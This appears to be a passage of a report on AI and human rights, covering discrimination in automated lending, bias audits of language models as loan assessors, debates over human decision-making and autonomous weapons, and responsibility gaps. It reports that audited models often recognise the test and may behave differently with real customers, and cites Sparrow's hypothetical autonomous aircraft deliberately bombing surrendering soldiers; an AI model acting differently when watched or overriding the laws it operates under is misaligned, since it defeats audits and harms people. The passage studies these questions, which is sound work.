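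The timing of the review also matters. The records that cleared Richardson and Lipps existed before their arrests. Investigators would have found them if they had been required to check where each suspect was at the time of the crime before asking for a warrant. Even without that check, an interview in the first days would have shortened the harm. Lipps waited 108 days in Tennessee, even though people formally made every decision.

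## Credit scoring and automated lending

Lenders use AI with every degree of autonomy, sometimes within one bank. A mistaken refusal usually does far less harm than a wrongful arrest, but lenders make decisions about millions of people, and a small unfairness in each decision can cost a group hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Lending also provides some of the best evidence that taking people out of a decision can reduce discrimination, although one well-known result now looks weaker than it did at first.

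### From a loan officer to no officer

| Arrangement | How the lender decides | What a person contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Officer with a file | An officer reads payslips and bank statements and judges whether the applicant will repay | The whole judgment |
| Officer with a score | Software estimates the risk, and an officer weighs the estimate against the file | The decision |
| Score with a cut-off | Software refuses everyone above a set level of risk, and an officer sees only exceptions | A judgment in a few cases |
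| No officer | Software checks the documents, decides and often sets the price | Nothing in the individual case |

People choose the cut-off, usually on commercial grounds. Suppose a lender earns €300 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses €2,700 on one that the borrower does not. If *p* is the probability of default, meaning that the borrower stops repaying, the lender's expected profit on a loan is

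300(1 − *p*) − 2,700*p* = 300 − 3,000*p*

The lender's expected profit falls to zero when *p*, the estimated risk of default, is 10%, so it refuses anyone with a higher estimate. Refusing 100 applicants whose risk really is 11% makes business sense, but it denies loans to 89 people who would have repaid. A better score would distinguish more of them from the other 11, though no score could do so perfectly.

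Many lenders charge riskier borrowers more instead of refusing them. Discrimination can therefore show up in the price of a loan even if the lender approves everyone.

### What a loan has to do with rights

Lending affects several rights, most obviously equal treatment. It also affects privacy, because bank statements can reveal a person's illnesses, religion and relationships. Applicants need to know why they were refused in order to contest the decision.

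The fourth is the right to an adequate standard of living, which includes housing, under the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. People who are refused a mortgage can usually rent, so a refusal rarely makes them homeless, but it can affect where they live and what they own. In the United States, 72.4% of households in the majority group owned their home in 2017, compared with 48.4% of Latino and 43.0% of Black households, according to slides by Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019), *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*. Lending discrimination might explain part of that gap, but the slides do not include an estimate of how much.

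Wrongly approving a loan can also harm the applicant, who may be left with debts they cannot repay and a damaged credit record, and may lose their home if the loan was a mortgage. Both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals can therefore hurt the applicant, whereas the two kinds of error in bail decisions, wrongful detention and wrongful release, mostly hurt different people.

### Mortgage prices with and without a loan officer

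Discrimination in lending is hard to prove because a lender can always reply that the borrower was a worse risk. Bartlett and colleagues found a way around this using Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies that take over the default risk on many American mortgages in return for a fee. The companies set the fee from a grid based mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the home. The lender pays the same fee for two borrowers in the same cell of the grid, so credit risk cannot explain why it charges one of them a higher interest rate.

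The 2019 working paper "Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era" found that Latino and Black borrowers paid 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more than others on home purchase loans and 3.6 more on refinance loans. On a $300,000 mortgage, 7.9 basis points cost about $237 a year. Across the market, the extra interest came to $765 million a year. The paper also estimated that the gap was about 40% smaller at "fintech" lenders, which took applications online and priced loans by algorithm, than at lenders who dealt with borrowers face to face.

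The version that Bartlett and colleagues published in 2022 only partly supports this last finding. Minority borrowers still overpaid by more than $450 million a year, but on loans handled by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the gap was similar at fintech and other lenders. Fintech lenders had a smaller gap only on some mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration, a government agency: those issued in 2009–2015, and refinancing loans issued in 2018–2019.

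Software can overcharge a group even when nobody involved is prejudiced. Suppose a pricing program learns that applicants from certain districts usually accept the first offer, perhaps because few lenders have branches there. The lender earns more if the program quotes them a slightly higher rate, and if most of those applicants are Black or Latino, this creates a racial gap in rates. Replacing the loan officer with software removes the officer's bias, but the lender still has an interest in charging what each customer will accept.

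The comparison has other limits. Borrowers choose their lender, so the customers of the two kinds of lender may differ in ways the data do not show. A borrower can also pay a larger fee upfront for a lower rate, so part of a gap in rates may not reflect a difference in total cost. The two kinds of lender also overlap. By 2019, 45% of the largest US mortgage lenders offered online or app-based loans, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*.

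### Black-owned firms and the pandemic loans

Stronger evidence for automation comes from the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP), through which small American businesses borrowed $806 billion during the COVID-19 pandemic. Private lenders handled the applications and the federal government guaranteed the loans, so the lenders bore almost no risk but still decided which firms to serve.

Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, found that Black-owned firms got their loans mainly from automated fintech lenders, especially in places with high racial animus. In an earlier version of the study, they estimated that Black-owned firms were 12.1 percentage points more likely than other firms to have borrowed from a fintech lender, after accounting for postcode, industry, loan size and approval date. Small and mid-sized banks, where personal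 judgment probably mattered most, were the least likely to lend to Black-owned firms (NBER, *Racial Disparities in Paycheck Protection Program Lending*, 2021).

The 12.1-point figure reflects where firms borrowed, and some firms may have preferred an online lender. Stronger evidence comes from traditional banks, whose lending to Black-owned firms rose when they automated their loan processing. Because this compares banks with themselves, differences between banks cannot easily explain the increase. Howell and colleagues report that differences in how firms applied, their existing bank relationships, their performance or their fraud rates do not fully account for the findings either.

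Howell and colleagues offer three explanations for why automated lending widened access to credit, and reduced prejudice is only one of them. A small loan takes an employee about as long to process as a large one, so automation makes small loans worthwhile for banks, which helped Black-owned firms. Online applications also reach places where a bank has no branch. These two effects would widen access even if every loan officer were fair.

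The programme was also unusual because the government carried the risk, so lenders had to check documents and eligibility but had little reason to predict who would default. The study therefore supports automating the paperwork, but it provides little evidence about software that estimates risk, which causes most of the worry about automated lending.

### When a better model widens the gap

*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) used US mortgage data to compare default predictions from a traditional statistical model with those from machine learning, which can fit more complicated patterns. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning. According to a summary of the study, approvals would probably rise in every group, but average prices could rise for Black and Hispanic borrowers.

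A more accurate model can do this without using race. In the following invented example, 300 borrowers have low, medium or high debts, with 100 in each class. The older model can only fit a straight line to the three default rates, while the newer one predicts each rate correctly.

| Debts | True default rate | Older model's estimate | Newer model's estimate | Majority borrowers | Minority borrowers |
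|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4% | 3% | 4% | 50 | 50 |
| Medium | 4% | 6% | 4% | 80 | 20 |
| High | 10% | 9% | 10% | 50 | 50 |

The older model's average risk estimate is 6% for both groups. The newer model's is 5.7% for the majority and 6.5% for the minority. The older model overestimated the risk of people with medium debts, most of whom belong to the majority, and underestimated the risk of people with low or high debts. Correcting these errors helps people with medium debts and hurts everyone else.

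Machine learning can also infer a borrower's race from permitted information. A combination of income, loan size and property type may indicate race even if none of them reveals much alone. *Predictably Unequal?* calls this triangulation. The study attributed the wider price gap mainly to the newer model's flexibility (see table) and less to triangulation, so deleting every suspicious variable would leave most of the gap.

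This finding is consistent with the evidence from the pandemic loans because the two studies examined different changes. Howell and colleagues studied what happens when people do less of the work, and Fuster and colleagues studied what happens when the score changes. A bank that kept all its loan officers but gave them the newer score would pass on the same differences, and it could not count on the officers to correct them. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, bankers and recruiters often overrode a biased model but still failed to remove its bias.

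#### The US rule on indirect discrimination

Whether such a gap is unlawful depends on the law against indirect discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate impact. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and several other characteristics, and Regulation B sets out the details. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the disparate impact test from Regulation B (CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*). Neutral criteria now break the rule only if a lender designs or applies them as stand-ins for a protected characteristic, intending to favour or disadvantage a group, according to Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*.

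That change matters a great deal for automated lending because a model that reconstructs race from other data does so without anyone intending it. Before the rule took effect on 21 July, the CFPB had already told Congress that it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead (Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026)).

Fair housing groups and two companies that test lending models for bias sued in May over the CFPB's revised Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) rule, and written arguments will run until January 2027 (Mondaq, *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association brought a second case on 29 October (Rouzer 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). A win might not help people whom lenders treat unfairly in the meantime, because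 ECOA protects lenders who follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes it down (National Law Review, *ECOA's Safe Harbor*). Mortgage applicants have more protection than other borrowers, because the Fair Housing Act and many state laws still recognized disparate impact when the CFPB issued its rule (Mondaq).

### Language models as loan assessors

A language model can read a loan application much as a loan officer would, without anyone first building a scoring formula. Researchers test such models for bias by sending them two copies of an application that differ only in the applicant's race, or in a name that suggests it.

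In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), five models acted as mortgage officers and proposed interest rates. When the prompt briefly described the loan and directly stated the applicant's race, three of them produced a racial gap at least as large as the 13.1 basis points that an earlier study found in human lending. More detail about the applicant generally shrank the gap, but four of the five models still showed a larger gap than the earlier study found after accounting for similar details.

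Those models were mostly small and are now old. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models in hiring, lending and medical triage, varying only the name. They had planned 36 comparisons. Testing that many at the usual 5% threshold would produce about two false alarms by chance, so they applied a stricter standard, and no comparison met it. Their method did detect disparities they had planted, so it could find bias of that size.

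The result is reassuring but has a serious weakness, because the models almost always recognised an obvious audit and may behave differently with real customers. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* also found that models favoured the first candidate in a list, an effect as large as any demographic effect it measured. An applicant who loses a loan because of the order of the files has received an arbitrary decision, even though it is not racial discrimination.

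Bias can also enter before anybody assesses the applicant. *MortarBench* (2026) tested AI agents that prepare mortgage files. The researchers added payments to bank statements, varied the payer's name, and checked whether the agent marked the payment as coming from abroad. Seven standard models did so for only 15.7% of payments from people with English names. The rate for other names was on average 58 percentage points higher, and a redesigned agent cut this gap to 33 points. If a lender asks for proof of where foreign money came from, an applicant who receives money from a relative with an Arabic name will have to supply more documents than one whose relative has an English name. The loan officer reviewing the file would see only that some documents are missing.

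Automation makes discrimination in lending easier to test for, provided that the lender allows the test and the model does not detect it and respond differently. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) submitted 1,500 pairs of applications to a program, with each pair identical except that one had a Black name and the other a White name. The same test would not work on a loan officer, who would quickly notice the repeated applications.

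### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

An American lender that refuses an application must normally send a notice within 30 days that gives the specific reasons or tells the applicant of the right to ask for them (Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*). Under Regulation B, these must be the principal reasons and must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered" (quoted in Cooley's *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications Based on AI*, 2023). A lender cannot write only that the applicant failed to reach the required score. Under the regulation's appendix (reproduced by CustomsMobile), a lender also may not tick the nearest reason on the sample form if that was not the real one.

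If a credit report contributed to the decision, the lender must provide a separate notice with the score, the name of the agency that supplied the report, and an explanation of the applicant's rights to a free copy and to dispute errors (Consumer Compliance Outlook). The applicant can then find out, for example, that the agency has recorded a stranger's unpaid bill under her name.

A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so a notice may say "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short (America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*). Someone who has lived at the same address for eleven years would learn little from that notice.

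The CFPB issued two circulars on how these duties apply to AI. Circular 2022-03 covered refusals based on complex algorithms, and Circular 2023-03 covered lenders who rely on the sample forms when the listed reasons do not fit. The bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. The regulation, its appendix and its official commentary still apply, and the 2026 amendments dealt with other matters. A lender that cannot tell why its model refused somebody therefore still breaks the rule if it guesses at a reason, though the regulator is now less likely to tell it so.

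### Explanation and human review in the EU

In Europe, applicants recently gained a right to a fuller explanation. An Austrian phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet had counted against her. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), and she wanted to know what had gone wrong.

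On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025) on what people can demand when a decision about them is automated in the sense of the SCHUFA ruling. They are entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a form they can understand. The explanation must enable them to challenge the decision, according to the Court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Handing over a formula would not be enough. It might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, for instance that she would have passed with one fewer recent change of address.

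Companies do not have to publish their algorithms, but a company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests (CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*). This closes much of the gap that the SCHUFA case exposed.

The ruling applies only to automated decisions, but the European Union's new Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), also protects borrowers when an officer makes the decision. Article 18 gives them a right to human intervention whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. They can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, give their own view, and request a review of the decision. If the lender rejects their application, it must also tell them, where relevant, that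 it used automated processing and how they can contest the result.

The directive also requires lenders to base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances. They may not use sensitive data, such as health data, or information from social networks, according to the European Parliament. A lender that later finds a mistake in its assessment cannot cancel the loan or worsen its terms unless the borrower knowingly withheld or falsified information.

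Two limits reduce the directive's value for human rights. It excludes loans secured by a mortgage, the kind of credit that matters most for housing. It also works through national laws, which member states had to adopt by 20 November 2025 and apply from 20 November 2026. If a country is late, borrowers there generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private bank.

### Before the decision or on appeal

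American evidence suggests that loan officers' discretion before a lending decision can be a source of discrimination. European rules mostly involve a person after the decision. For ordinary consumer credit, that is probably better, because the applicant can then supply information missing from the file.

Suppose software refuses 3,000 of 10,000 applicants, and 150 of those refusals rest on a data error, such as another person's debt. An officer who reads every refusal before it goes out sees the same wrong data the software used and might catch 20% of the errors. An applicant who appeals can tell the officer that the debt belongs to someone else, and the officer can then check, so suppose appeals correct 80%.

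| | Mistaken refusals that reach a person who can correct them | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Officer reads all 3,000 refusals beforehand | 150 | 30 |
| Appeal, after a vague notice that moves 10% to appeal | 15 | 12 |
| Appeal, after a notice that names the debt and moves 50% to appeal | 75 | 60 |

The figures are invented, but they show that the value of an appeal depends on the notice. If the notice gives only "insufficient credit history" as the reason, few people will see that anything is wrong, and the right to appeal protects applicants less than having an officer read the files. The MiDAS notices in Michigan failed in a similar way.

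Appeals work better in lending than in policing because a refused applicant usually loses only weeks, and a successful appeal can restore most of what was lost. They work badly when the applicant faces a deadline. A family that wins its appeal after the seller has accepted another offer has still lost the house, so a mortgage lender has good reason to have an officer call applicants before refusing them.

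Appeals also bring back loan officers' discretion. Officers may believe some applicants more readily than others, and people who are confident with paperwork are more likely to appeal. A lender could reduce both problems by recording appeals and their outcomes by group, and by letting officers reverse a refusal only if they record the fact that the software had wrong or lacked.

An appeal would not have helped most of the borrowers in the mortgage study. They got their loans at a rate about eight basis points too high, so they had no refusal to contest, and they had no way of knowing what other customers paid. Detecting this kind of harm requires access to thousands of loans and a legal reason to compare them. In the United States, the new Regulation B has weakened that legal reason.

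## Whether some decisions need a human however accurate the machine

A borrower who appeals to a loan officer mainly wants a mistake corrected, but some lawyers and philosophers argue that a person must make certain decisions even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. On this view, a machine that decides alone can violate someone's rights even when its decision is correct. If they are right, giving machines more autonomy over those decisions raises human rights risk, whatever the error rates.

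### Two thought experiments

Suppose a country replaces its criminal judges with software. An appeal court would correct 100 of every 1,000 sentences passed by the judges, but only 20 of every 1,000 passed by the software. The software gives a burglar three years, as a careful judge would have, but no person has read his file or listened to him.

Suppose an army has a weapon that finds and attacks enemy fighters by itself. When soldiers choose the targets, 10 of every 100 people they attack turn out to be civilians. When the weapon chooses, the figure is 4. The weapon then kills a fighter whom any soldier could lawfully have shot.

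The law already accepts that a correct result can violate a right. A court that convicts a guilty man without letting him answer the charge denies him a fair trial, even if a proper hearing would have ended in the same verdict. It is harder to identify something missing from a machine's decision that only a person could supply.

### Dignity

In a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, argued that it might be inherently wrong to let autonomous weapons decide whom to kill, even if they could obey the law of war and save lives on average. If it was, he argued, no level of technical competence could justify using them. He asked states to suspend the development and use of these weapons until they had agreed on international rules.

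His argument starts from the idea that every human life has a worth that others must consider before they take it. This requires understanding what the victim would lose, and a machine does not understand that because it cannot die and has no morality. It therefore kills a person as if disposing of an object, without anyone having considered whether he should die.

The dignity argument is weakest in how much it demands of human soldiers. An artillery crew fires at map coordinates and may never learn who was there. If dignity requires somebody to weigh each life, much ordinary warfare already violates it. A defender can reply that the crew's commander at least knew the place and time of the attack. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. This reply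 makes the wrong a matter of degree, much greater for a weapon that searches a province for a week than for one that watches a single ridge for ten minutes.

The law professor Yuval Shany, a former member of the UN Human Rights Committee, applies the idea to civilian life in *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* (2025). He observes that AI systems cannot feel empathy or see a person as more than a collection of data points, and suggests that respect for people as human beings could justify a new norm against automated authority as such. He also objects that prediction software treats people as members of groups when they have a claim to be treated as individuals. That objection applies equally to a judge who relies on a risk score, so it is a reason to restrict this kind of evidence for both humans and machines.

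### Mercy and reasons

Mercy means treating someone less harshly than the rules allow because of something particular to them. A judge might learn that a burglar took back tools his former employer had refused to return, and give him a lighter sentence. Programmers can write leniency into software, but only for circumstances they foresaw or that appear in past cases.

International law gives this ground some support. The UN Human Rights Committee considers mandatory death sentences arbitrary because they prevent a court from taking the offender's circumstances into account. A human judge pronounces these sentences, and the fault lies in the rule that limits the judge's discretion, much as the wage-averaging rule limited the discretion of Michigan's investigators. Software that could respond to everything a defendant submitted might take those circumstances into account where a judge bound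 by such a rule cannot.

Mercy is also uneven. During the First World War, the British poet Robert Graves had a bathing German soldier in his rifle sights. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the soldier. A judge's discretion can also disadvantage a whole group, as it did Black defendants in Virginia.

The duty to give reasons is a stronger argument for requiring a human. Courts must explain their judgments, and Shany argues that a decision nobody can explain looks arbitrary to the person it affects. It may also breach the bans on arbitrary detention and arbitrary interference with privacy. This counts against opaque software, but some programs can list which factors they used and how much each one counted. A judge cannot always do that, because she may not know that a defendant's accent influenced her.

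### Being heard

Under Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the police must bring anyone they arrest on suspicion of a crime promptly before a judge or a similar officer. In *Schiesser v. Switzerland* (1979), the European Court of Human Rights held that this officer must personally hear the detainee. On that reading, software could not decide alone whether to keep someone detained, however accurate it was. This is one of the clearest legal bases for a right to a human decision, though it covers only detention.

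A hearing lets people say something nobody expected to someone who can change the outcome because of it. Software could provide part of this, since a language model can read a defendant's statement and ask follow-up questions. It is less clear that software could provide the rest. A defendant may want a member of the community that is about to imprison him to face him on its behalf, and a program does not give him that, however accurately it processes his words.

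A hearing on appeal may be enough for someone refused a loan, but it comes too late for someone already in jail. Combat is different because soldiers do not give enemy fighters a hearing before attacking them. They must still recognise a fighter who is trying to surrender, and the law forbids attacking him. The right to be heard therefore strongly supports keeping human judges, but the case against an accurate weapon has to rest mainly on dignity.

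### Objections

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, rejected a general right to a human decision by the state in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He concluded that none of four possible grounds justifies the right across the board: accuracy, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the worry that automated decisions are poorly reasoned and ignore the individual, or wider harm to society. He instead proposed a right, enforceable in court, to a well-calibrated machine decision. A risk score is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the people it rates as having a 30% risk of reoffending do reoffend.

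Huq's proposal suits bail better than sentencing, because a court can later find out whether a released defendant came back, but no later event shows whether a burglar deserved three years. Software can make "fewer mistakes" in sentencing only when measured against what appeal judges would have decided, so the standard still comes from people. If judges stopped passing sentences, software trained on their past decisions would keep applying the views they held when they stopped. This is a good reason to keep human judges even for someone who rejects the dignity argument.

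A second objection is that potential victims are owed accuracy first. In the thought experiment, if the army refuses the weapon, soldiers kill six more civilians in every 100 attacks, and enemy fighters die by a soldier's decision instead of a machine's. The civilians would probably choose the weapon. Its opponents can reply that some acts are wrong whatever they prevent, as many people believe about torture, but they can hardly say so on behalf of the civilians who would die. A better reply is that the army might attack more often with the weapon. If it launched three times as many attacks because they were easier, the weapon would kill 12 civilians for every 10 that soldiers would have killed.

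In medicine, the same objection could even support a right to AI. Shany notes that people may invoke the right to the highest attainable standard of health to claim access to AI that outperforms humans. A hospital that insisted on a less accurate doctor would then have to justify that choice.

Human decision-makers can also be cruel. Heyns himself accepted that robots would not kill out of revenge or panic, and that they would not torture or rape unless someone programmed them to. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Being killed by someone who despises you does not seem more dignified than being killed by a machine.

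Soldiers can refuse cruel orders, and some have refused to fire on crowds. Heyns warned that governments could use autonomous weapons to suppress their own populations, since robots do not question their commanders. Replacing soldiers with these weapons protects civilians from undisciplined troops but puts them at greater risk from a ruthless government.

### Judging a person and performing a task

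Hardly anyone thinks that a person should approve each time a car brakes. The table compares braking with the decisions in the thought experiments.

| | Sentencing | Killing in war | Braking a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the decision | To punish a particular person | To kill a particular person | To avoid harming anyone |
| What the person affected could say beforehand | A great deal | Almost nothing, except to surrender | Nothing |
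| Cost of waiting for a human decision | Usually small | Sometimes lives | Often lives |

If a self-driving car fails to stop and kills a pedestrian, the death is an accident that neither the pedestrian nor the passenger wanted. The main human rights concern is how often such accidents happen, which depends mostly on the car's accuracy. A criminal sentence or an attack on a fighter, however, harms someone on purpose, so the person harmed can demand a justification even if nothing went wrong.

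The distinction this suggests, between judging a person and performing a task, is too simple. A speed camera finds people guilty of an offence, yet few drivers want an official to consider each fine. Lending software judges whether people are reliable, but an appeal to a person afterwards is usually enough. MiDAS was more serious because it accused people of deliberate fraud. The need for a human seems greatest when a decision blames someone or deliberately causes grave harm.

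Some tasks that don't involve judging anyone may need people too. Shany suggests that patients, children or elderly people might have a right to refuse care provided entirely by AI systems. Human contact is part of what they need from care, and even a faultless robot can't provide it.

#### A car that must choose whom to endanger

Suppose a load falls off a lorry in front of a driverless car. The car will hit two people if it brakes in its lane and one person on the pavement if it swerves. Its software now selects who may die, which looks much more like the weapon's decision.

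A human driver would not help much, because someone with less than a second to react before a crash would not weigh anybody's life. People made the deliberate choice earlier, when they decided how the car should behave. In 2017, a German government ethics commission on automated driving ruled out choosing victims by age, sex or physical condition. It also held that programmers cannot settle genuine dilemmas in advance with a standard rule, though general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable.

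Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had dealt with a similar choice in 2006, when it struck down a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked passenger plane to save people on the ground. The judges held that the state would be treating the passengers as mere objects. The order would have violated their dignity even though a human minister would have given it, perhaps after careful thought. Dignity therefore restricts the grounds on which anyone may choose victims, and a car that spared the young at the expense of the old would violate it even if a minister had approved the program. Human decision-making can add public rules, made in advance by people who have to defend them.

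The difference between targeting people and preventing harm also appears in the debate on weapons. Some warships carry guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles because a crew would be too slow, and these guns attract little opposition. According to A News, the international coalition Stop Killer Robots wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict other autonomous weapons.

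### General Comment 36

The Human Rights Committee monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and publishes its interpretations as general comments, which do not bind states but carry considerable weight. In General Comment 36 (2018), on the right to life, the Committee warned that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult legal and ethical questions, including who is legally responsible for their use, a problem the philosopher Robert Sparrow had raised in 2007. The Committee said states should not develop or use such weapons, in war or in peace, unless it has been established that their use complies with the right to life and other international law.

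The Committee mentions compassion, as Heyns might have, but does not declare autonomous weapons wrong in themselves. In effect, a state that wants one must first show that it can be used lawfully. This is hardest to show in peacetime, when police may use potentially lethal force only if strictly necessary against an imminent threat. A machine would have to tell whether a man holding a knife is about to attack or is frightened and about to drop it.

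### Twenty seconds for each target

In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, on an AI system called Lavender. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers approved its targets for bombing after about 20 seconds each, often checking only that the target was a man. According to the report, the army had examined a sample and found that about 10% of the people marked had little or no connection to militant groups.

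The army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful. The 20-second figure comes from the officers' accounts, and no independent body has published an examination of the approvals.

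Lavender, like the Israeli system The Gospel, reportedly helps to select targets. It is not an autonomous weapon. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) distinguishes such aids from weapons that decide and attack without a person. On the five-step scale, Lavender is at the step where the system waits for approval.

If the officers' accounts are accurate, their review was nominal. Checking that a target was male would catch some women marked by mistake, but not a phone that had changed hands or a man who shared a militant's name. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If 10% were wrong, 3,700 of the people approved would have had little or no link to a militant group. A rule that requires only human approval would allow this because a person authorised every attack,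 even though nobody would have weighed those lives in Heyns's sense.

### The UN talks at the end of 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements for a possible instrument. The group's chair said they include "human judgment" and control to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. Under these elements, users must also be able to understand a weapon's likely effects.

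Kowalczewska (2024), in *Human oversight and risk-based approach to artificial intelligence*, argues that human dignity underlies both the oversight rules in the EU's AI Act, which excludes military uses, and the proposals on autonomous weapons. In the chair's account of the September text, human control has the narrower purpose of ensuring compliance with the law. If a weapon could one day comply better without a person, that purpose would no longer justify requiring one, but Heyns's argument still would.

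The requirement is also loose. Turkey accepted it on the understanding that it sets no new legal standard and does not demand constant direct control, according to another United Nations transcript. Russia said states should decide how to exercise control, and argued that such weapons could reduce the harm of war. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced the deletion of important paragraphs at the last minute. Critics cited in HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter* object that the text does not cover AI target selection of the kind reported in Gaza.

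In October, 163 states voted in the UN General Assembly for negotiating rules on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). Human Rights Watch and its partners wanted the treaty's review conference in November to approve a one-year negotiation of a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed opening negotiations, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

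The conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker result. The parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years, after some objected to the word "negotiate" (The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026)). They left open whether it would be binding. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and some observers now suggest moving the talks to a forum where a single state cannot block agreement, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Until states agree on stronger rules, autonomous weapons remain subject to the existing law of war and human rights law, which contain no specific ban on letting a machine choose whom to kill.

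## Accountability gaps and who answers for the harm

One of the UN Human Rights Committee's concerns about autonomous weapons was who would be legally responsible for an unlawful killing. The same question arises when a driverless car runs somebody over or a computer system wrongly flags a claimant for fraud. If nobody is held responsible, the victim may never learn what happened or receive compensation, and the people who could prevent similar harm have less reason to do so. Some philosophers think that sufficiently autonomous machines make these gaps in responsibility unavoidable. In practice, the law can close many of them by specifying in advance who is responsible, although some laws name the wrong person.

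### The argument for a responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with the ordinary practice of holding whoever had control of a machine responsible for what it does. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, usually in a manual. An operator who follows the manual answers for the results, but if the machine does something else, the manufacturer answers. The same applies to a candle, although its manual is unwritten. A man who burns down his house with a normal candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

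Machines that keep learning in use do not fit this pattern. Matthias imagined a vehicle on Mars that films the ground, records how difficult each stretch was to cross, and uses these records to judge new ground. It then drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not command this, and the programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the vehicle relied on experience it gathered after landing. Some systems also learn by trial and error. They have to make mistakes to improve, so a mistake does not necessarily mean that somebody built them badly.

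The argument has four steps:

1. People answer for an outcome only if they could foresee it and had enough control over it.
2. Some machines change their own behaviour in use, so neither the maker nor the operator could foresee or control what they did.
3. A machine cannot answer for its own actions.
4. For some harms, therefore, nobody answers.

Matthias did not think a human checker would help. His example was software that looks for lung cancer cells in tissue samples, meant for rural areas without a senior pathologist. An expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but a clinic with such an expert would not need the software. This argument is weaker for banks and police forces, which have qualified staff and buy software to save them time.

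In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that commits a war crime by deliberately bombing soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. Sparrow argues that if the programmers warned the army that the weapon might choose wrongly, the army accepted that risk. The programmers also become less responsible for the weapon's choices as it learns, just as parents are not responsible for what their grown-up children do.

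The commanding officer is a more natural candidate for responsibility. An officer is responsible for a shell that lands off target because he accepted that risk when he ordered the shot. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, Sparrow thinks it is unfair to punish the officer for a choice he did not make.

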